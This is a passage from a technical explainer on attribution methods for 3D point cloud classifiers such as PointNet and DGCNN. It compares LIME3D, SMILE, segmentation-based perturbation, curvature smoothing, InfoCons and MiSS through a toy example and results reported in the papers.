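Averaging also gives some credit to substitutes. If each sample of the five-point example keeps each point with probability 1/2, A supplies the first channel in 50% of samples and B in 25%, so B no longer looks irrelevant. But C still supplies the second channel whenever it is present, so the averaged map can be stable and still credit C for a channel the head ignores.

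Averaging maps from different orientations in this way is appropriate only if the network is insensitive to rotation. For an ordinary PointNet, the average would mix explanations of different computations. A separate map for each orientation, shown with the network's class score, is better.

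## What do explanations by region show that single points do not?

When neighbouring points can replace one another, no single point matters much, but the region they form can decide the label. In the five-point example, A and B each matter little alone. If we group A with B, group C with E and leave D on its own, removing these regions in turn lowers the class score by 2.4, 0 and 0.8. These three extra runs of the network are enough to identify A and B as the pair that matters most.

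The result depends on where we draw the boundaries. If we group B with C and E instead, the three drops are 0.3, 0 and 0.8, and the map no longer shows that A and B matter together. The result also depends on whether we leave the missing region empty or replace it with a smoother surface, noise or a piece of another object.

### Deleting regions at random

LIME3D, the version of LIME that Tan and Kotthaus built for point clouds, works in four steps:

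1. Divide the cloud into clusters. Farthest point sampling picks the starting centres, and K-means then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its points.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the cloud, delete a random selection of clusters from each, and run the network on all of them.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the fewer clusters the copy has lost.
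4. Fit a linear model that predicts the class score from the clusters present.

The last step chooses a constant b and a score φ꜀ for each cluster so as to minimize

Σⱼ wⱼ · ( F(Sⱼ) − b − Σ꜀ φ꜀ zⱼ꜀ )²

where wⱼ is the weight of copy j, and zⱼ꜀ is 1 if the copy contains cluster c and 0 if it doesn't. The method needs no gradients, so it works on any classifier that accepts clouds of different sizes.

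Deleting several clusters at a time gives credit to clusters that can substitute for one another. The table shows the fit for the five-point example, where each point is its own cluster, all 32 possible copies have equal weight, and the empty cloud scores zero.

| Point | Drop when removed alone | LIME score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.46 |
| B | 0 | 1.16 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| E | 0 | 0.04 |

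B scores nearly as high as A because half of the copies lack A, and in those copies B often supplies the first channel. C scores zero because its channel has no weight in the head. Critical points, gradients and FBI each give the wrong result for B, C or both.

If the weights in step 3 strongly favour nearly complete copies, the scores approach the drops in the middle column, and B falls back to zero. Tan and Kotthaus also tested KernelSHAP, which they describe as differing from LIME only in its weights. They deleted the clusters with the most positive scores from one set of clouds and those with the most negative scores from another, then checked whether the class score moved in opposite directions. On a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), LIME got 0.62 and KernelSHAP −0.21 when they deleted 15% of the clusters. Integrated gradients got 0.48 and plain gradients −0.57. They attribute KernelSHAP's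 result to weights that favour copies that have lost almost everything and no longer resemble the object. As in other deletion tests, LIME has a built-in advantage.

The linear model fits the network poorly, accounting for about 35% of the weighted variance in PointNet's scores with 128 clusters. A sum of separate cluster scores can't represent a case where losing A matters a lot when B is also missing but very little when B is present. Larger clusters might keep more substitutes together, but Tan and Kotthaus warn that they can also combine points that support the label with points that count against it, so that their effects cancel out. Smaller clusters need more copies. When every point was its own cluster, 1,000 copies had to determine 1,024 scores, and the resulting maps no longer agreed with the others.

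*Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) changes how LIME calculates the weights. The paper's version of LIME compares which clusters are present in the copy and in the original, whereas SMILE compares the distributions of the points' coordinates. It uses measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which for one coordinate is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

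Switching from LIME to SMILE made almost no difference. On the aeroplane used for the comparison, the two methods produced identical maps. With 32 clusters, the best SMILE version explained 52% of the variance and LIME explained 51%, after an adjustment for the number of clusters. With 128 clusters, both figures were about 18%. One SMILE version has a weighted error about a hundred million times smaller than LIME's, but the unweighted errors are practically the same. Only the weights have shrunk, and multiplying them all by the same tiny number wouldn't change the fit.

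Ahmadi and colleagues also measured how stable the maps are by adding a ball of 30 stray points at ten different places and comparing the top-ranked clusters before and after. The overlap, which is the number of shared clusters divided by the number in either selection, averaged 0.78 for both methods. With 32 clusters, the maps stabilized only after about 750 copies.

Region maps are easier to describe in words than scattered points, which helps us understand mistakes. Tan and Kotthaus examined flower pots that PointNet labelled "plant" and found that the plant above the pot received most of the positive score. They think the label is ambiguous, since either answer is reasonable for a pot with a plant in it. In some misclassified bathtubs, the tap scored highest, perhaps because few bathtubs in the training data have one.

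Ahmadi and colleagues count 18 people in ModelNet40's test set, of whom PointNet recognized 11. Most of the figures hold something like a sword or a gun, and these objects scored high in the SMILE maps. PointNet had trouble with figures that held nothing, which suggests that it partly recognizes people by their weapons. We could test this by deleting the weapons from the figures it recognized and running it again.

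### Choosing the boundaries

K-means divides a cloud by distance, so its clusters may not match parts such as seats or legs. In *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation*, the most important region of a chair changed with the number of clusters. With three clusters, it was the top of the chair. As the number rose to 12, the highest scores moved to a front corner of the seat and the bottom of a leg.

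The paper considers clustering unreliable for this reason, but each of these maps may be correct for its own regions, because deleting the whole top of a chair is a different experiment from deleting a twelfth of the chair. It would be a mistake to say that either map shows "the important part" without saying which parts were compared.

The paper's method uses 16 part-segmentation networks, one for each object class in its dataset. The classifier first labels the object, and the matching segmentation network divides it into two to six named parts, such as "wings" or "engines". A clustering step can split a part made of separate pieces, such as the two wheels of a motorbike. On one motorbike, the front wheel mattered more than the rear wheel.

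To remove a part, the method moves all its points onto a random point of the remaining object. This avoids the heap at the centre that PCSAM's substitution creates. PointNet returned the same 16 class scores whether an aeroplane's wings were moved to a point on the tail or to one on the fuselage. It uses max pooling, and extra copies of a point already in the cloud can't change any maximum. For PointNet, even with T-Nets, the move is therefore exactly equivalent to deletion. For DGCNN it isn't, because a heap of points changes the features of nearby points wherever it lies.

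A part's score doesn't show whether removing the part raised or lowered the class score, so a part that counts against the label can score as highly as one that supports it. A second version collapses every part except one to test whether the remaining part is enough on its own.

In a comparison of eight aeroplanes by named part, the wings scored highest on the four with two engines, and the fuselage scored highest on the four with four engines. On the four-engine aeroplanes, the engines had become substitutes for the wings. They are a separate part, so they remain when the wings are removed, and two engines on each side still roughly mark where the wings were. Grouping points into parts deals with substitutes inside a part, but one part can still replace another.

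With so few parts, we can solve this by trying every combination. Six parts, each present or absent, give only 64 combinations, far fewer than LIME's 1,000 copies. For the aeroplanes, it would be enough to remove the wings and engines together and compare the drop with the drops from removing each alone.

The method is also limited by its segmentation networks, which were only 65–80% accurate and need training data with labelled parts for every new class. When the classifier is wrong, the method picks the wrong segmentation network. If a chair is labelled "table", for example, a network trained on tables divides it into table parts. This matters because misclassified objects are often the ones we most want to understand. The paper suggests letting a person choose the segmentation network in such cases.

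### Smoothing a region instead of deleting it

Deleting a region leaves a hole, and the network may react to the hole. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Point Cloud Classifiers by Curvature Smoothing*, keep all the points and flatten the details of the surface instead. For each point p, their algorithm fits a plane to the neighbouring points and finds h, the closest position to p on that plane. It then moves the point twice:

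p′ = p + 0.7 · (h − p)

p″ = p′ − 1.0 · (h′ − p′)

where h′ is the closest position on a new plane, fitted after the first move. The first move flattens bumps and corners, and the second stops the object from shrinking. After 80 rounds, a closed surface is close to a sphere. A similar step in two dimensions turns a flat sheet into a disc.

The method, called PCI-GOS, then learns a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each point, where 0 leaves the point where it is and 1 smooths it fully. It minimizes

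L_del + L_ins + λ · (average mask value)

L_del is the average class score as smoothing spreads from the masked points to the whole object, so it is low if smoothing the masked points quickly lowers the score. L_ins is minus the average class score as detail returns to the rest of an object that starts with only the masked points sharp. The last term keeps the mask small, since smoothing everything would be an easy way to lower the class score. Each object takes about 30 optimization steps, and each step uses 20 clouds for each of the two averages, for a total of about 1,200 forward and backward passes.

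A mask with 256 values spread over the 1,024 points gave the best results. A mask with a separate value for each point did worse in both the deletion and insertion tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that the larger mask is harder to optimize.

They compared their maps with PCSAM's on PointConv, a network that applies a form of convolution to point clouds. The deletion tests delete or smooth the highest-scoring points first, and the insertion tests restore them first. Each figure is the class score averaged over the course of the test.

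| Test | Better result | PCSAM | Curvature smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing points | lower | 0.260 | 0.221 |
| Restoring smoothed points | higher | 0.422 | 0.450 |
| Deleting points | lower | 0.279 | 0.407 |
| Restoring deleted points | higher | 0.498 | 0.522 |

Each method performs best on the deletion test that removes information the same way the method does. The gap is especially large when points are deleted, so a point can matter a great deal to the network if it disappears but much less if it stays and the surface around it is smoothed. Curvature smoothing performs best on both insertion tests. Its lead when points are restored is small, but it is the more interesting result because the method never trains on missing points.

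Chen and colleagues think the insertion results reflect a preference for whole surfaces. On a tent, their map highlighted the flat ground, while PCSAM highlighted points along the frame. An outline alone might not help much in identifying a bookshelf, because dressers and wardrobes have similar outlines.

The network must still give a sphere some label, as it did with the collapsed cloud that PointNet classified as a guitar. Smoothing also can't remove a feature that is already smooth. If a network recognized an object by its roundness, the smoothed version would still be round, and the map could miss that feature.

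### Learning which features to keep

InfoCons, the method of Li and colleagues, doesn't start from a fixed set of regions. It looks for a subset C of the cloud x that says as much as possible about the label y while containing as little as possible of the rest:

maximize I(C, y) − β · I(x, C)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing from knowing another, and β sets the balance between the two aims. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a point cloud, so InfoCons works with the features z at one layer of the trained network. A small attention network produces a mask m with values between 0 and 1, which mixes the features with random noise ε:

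ẑ = m · z + (1 − m) · ε

The attention network then learns to maximize

log q(y | ẑ) − β · D(ẑ ‖ N(μ, σ²))

averaged over the training clouds. The first term is the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the label when it receives the mixed features. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the mixed features differ from pure noise with the same mean μ and variance σ² as the real ones. With β at zero, nothing discourages the mask from keeping everything. With a very large β, almost everything turns into noise. A point's score is the average of its mask values.

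An earlier form of the objective scaled the features down without adding noise. It worked on PointNet, but it gave nearly all points high scores on networks that group neighbouring points. Li and colleagues added the noise to correct this.

InfoCons's attention network takes about an hour to train for DGCNN, and then computes each map in a single forward pass. LIME and PCI-GOS test changes to the object they explain, but the trained InfoCons computes its map from the object's features without testing any changes to it. It could learn which parts usually matter for chairs and highlight them on a chair that the classifier recognizes in some other way. Replacing that chair's low-scoring features with noise and running the rest of the classifier would show whether the predicted label stays the same.

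Li and colleagues use these maps to explain why DGCNN confused the plant and flower pot classes. They trace one error to the network missing the pot and another to its focus on the pot. LIME showed something similar for PointNet. The explanation is plausible, but the map doesn't prove it. If the pot was responsible, deleting it should change the label.

They also took one object that the network had misclassified as a sofa and sorted its points into four groups by score. The highest-scoring group followed the contour of a sofa, and the lowest was the seat, which sofas and benches have in common. The regions came from the scores, so no one had to define "contour" as a part in advance.

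The choice of layer matters a great deal, and Li and colleagues made it by hand for each network. They aimed for the deepest layer with more than 256 points, but three of the eight layers they chose (for PointMLP, MaskPoint and PCT) have 256 or fewer. They judged a map's quality partly by the variance of its scores, but high variance makes a map visually clearer without making it more faithful.

Li and colleagues still failed to find coherent parts on PCT after trying four values of β and several sizes of the attention network. They say that choosing the right layer is critical, but all the PCT layers they list have 256 points, so they had no finer layer to try.

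These maps may not be wrong. Li and colleagues want a map to be faithful and to form parts that make sense to people, but these aims can conflict. If PCT bases its decision on scattered evidence, a faithful map would be scattered too, and tuning the method until a chair leg appeared would make the map less faithful.

A highlighted region can be informative even when it is surprising. Li and colleagues adapted InfoCons to a network that finds objects in laser scans of road scenes, and used it to investigate why the network had missed a car just ahead. The map highlighted a short strip of laser points on the ground beneath the car. A method that divides the car into named parts couldn't have found this strip, because it isn't part of the car. A simple way to test whether the strip caused the miss would be to remove it and check whether the network then detects the car.

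### The smallest set of regions that keeps the label

Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, look for a group of regions that is enough to keep the label. For a set C of regions, they keep C unchanged, replace all the other regions at random and run the classifier f on the result, P̃(C). C is a minimal sufficient set for label y if

- the probability that f(P̃(C)) = y is at least τ, and
- for every smaller set contained in C, that probability is below τ.

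The method uses τ = 0.85. It divides each ModelNet40 object into 16 regions and each object from ShapeNet, another collection of 3D models, into 40. It forms these regions by running K-means on each point's position and local curvature, so a boundary is more likely to fall where a flat surface meets an edge.

The replacements come from a collection of patches cut from 32 training clouds. Each patch gets the same number of points as the region it replaces, roughly the same size and the same centre, and is rotated and shifted slightly at random. Xing and Lagniez prefer replacing regions to deleting them because replacement leaves no holes. An appendix describes a different method that draws replacement points from neighbouring regions, but the experiments and the settings use the patches.

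Testing all the combinations of 40 regions would take far too long, so a solver for logical constraints proposes promising sets, and the method tests each one on up to 500 altered clouds. If a set fails, the method also rules out all its subsets, and if a set succeeds, the method then looks only for smaller sets. This shortcut assumes that adding a region never makes a sufficient set insufficient, which can be false because a region may count against the label. The method guarantees the smallest set only if the assumption holds and the search finishes within its 60-second limit.

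A map of one minimal sufficient set can leave out a substitute. Suppose the network in the five-point example gives the label whenever the class score is above 2, and "absent" means deleted. A alone scores 3.0 and B alone scores 2.7, so each is a minimal sufficient set. A map that shows only A leaves B blank, as the map of critical points did.

The table compares MiSS with Anchors, an older method that searches for rules of the form "if these regions are present, the label is usually y". Precision is how often the label stays the same when the method keeps only the chosen regions.

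| Dataset and network | Anchors, precision | MiSS, precision | MiSS, coverage | MiSS, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 83.3% | 90.2% | 32.1% | 20 s |
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 58.6% | 87.0% | 14.9% | 39 s |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 95.8% | 97.2% | 46.3% | 21 s |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 93.8% | 95.0% | 45.2% | 36 s |

Coverage is the share of random selections of regions that include the whole explanation, so it gives a rough idea of how many regions the explanation contains. If each selection keeps each region with probability 1/2, coverage is about 50% for one region, 25% for two and 12.5% for three. The ShapeNet figures therefore suggest that a single region out of 40 was usually enough.

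The replacements probably leave much of the evidence for an object's label in place. This seems more plausible than a fortieth of the object containing nearly all the evidence. Each patch has the position and approximate size of the region it replaces, so a chair made of one original region and 39 patches from other objects still has roughly the outline of a chair. On ShapeNet, all the methods that Xing and Lagniez tested, including the baselines, had a precision between 93% and 98%, which suggests that it hardly mattered which regions they kept.

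There is no control in which every region of the cloud is replaced. By the definition above, if such clouds kept the label at least 85% of the time, the empty set would be sufficient and no single region could be a minimal explanation. But the algorithm marks the empty set as insufficient without running the network. Testing the empty set would take at most 500 runs per object.

On ModelNet40 with PointMLP, the choice of regions matters more: the label stayed the same 87% of the time with the regions MiSS chose and 59% with those Anchors chose. The 15% coverage suggests that MiSS needed about three of the 16 regions there.
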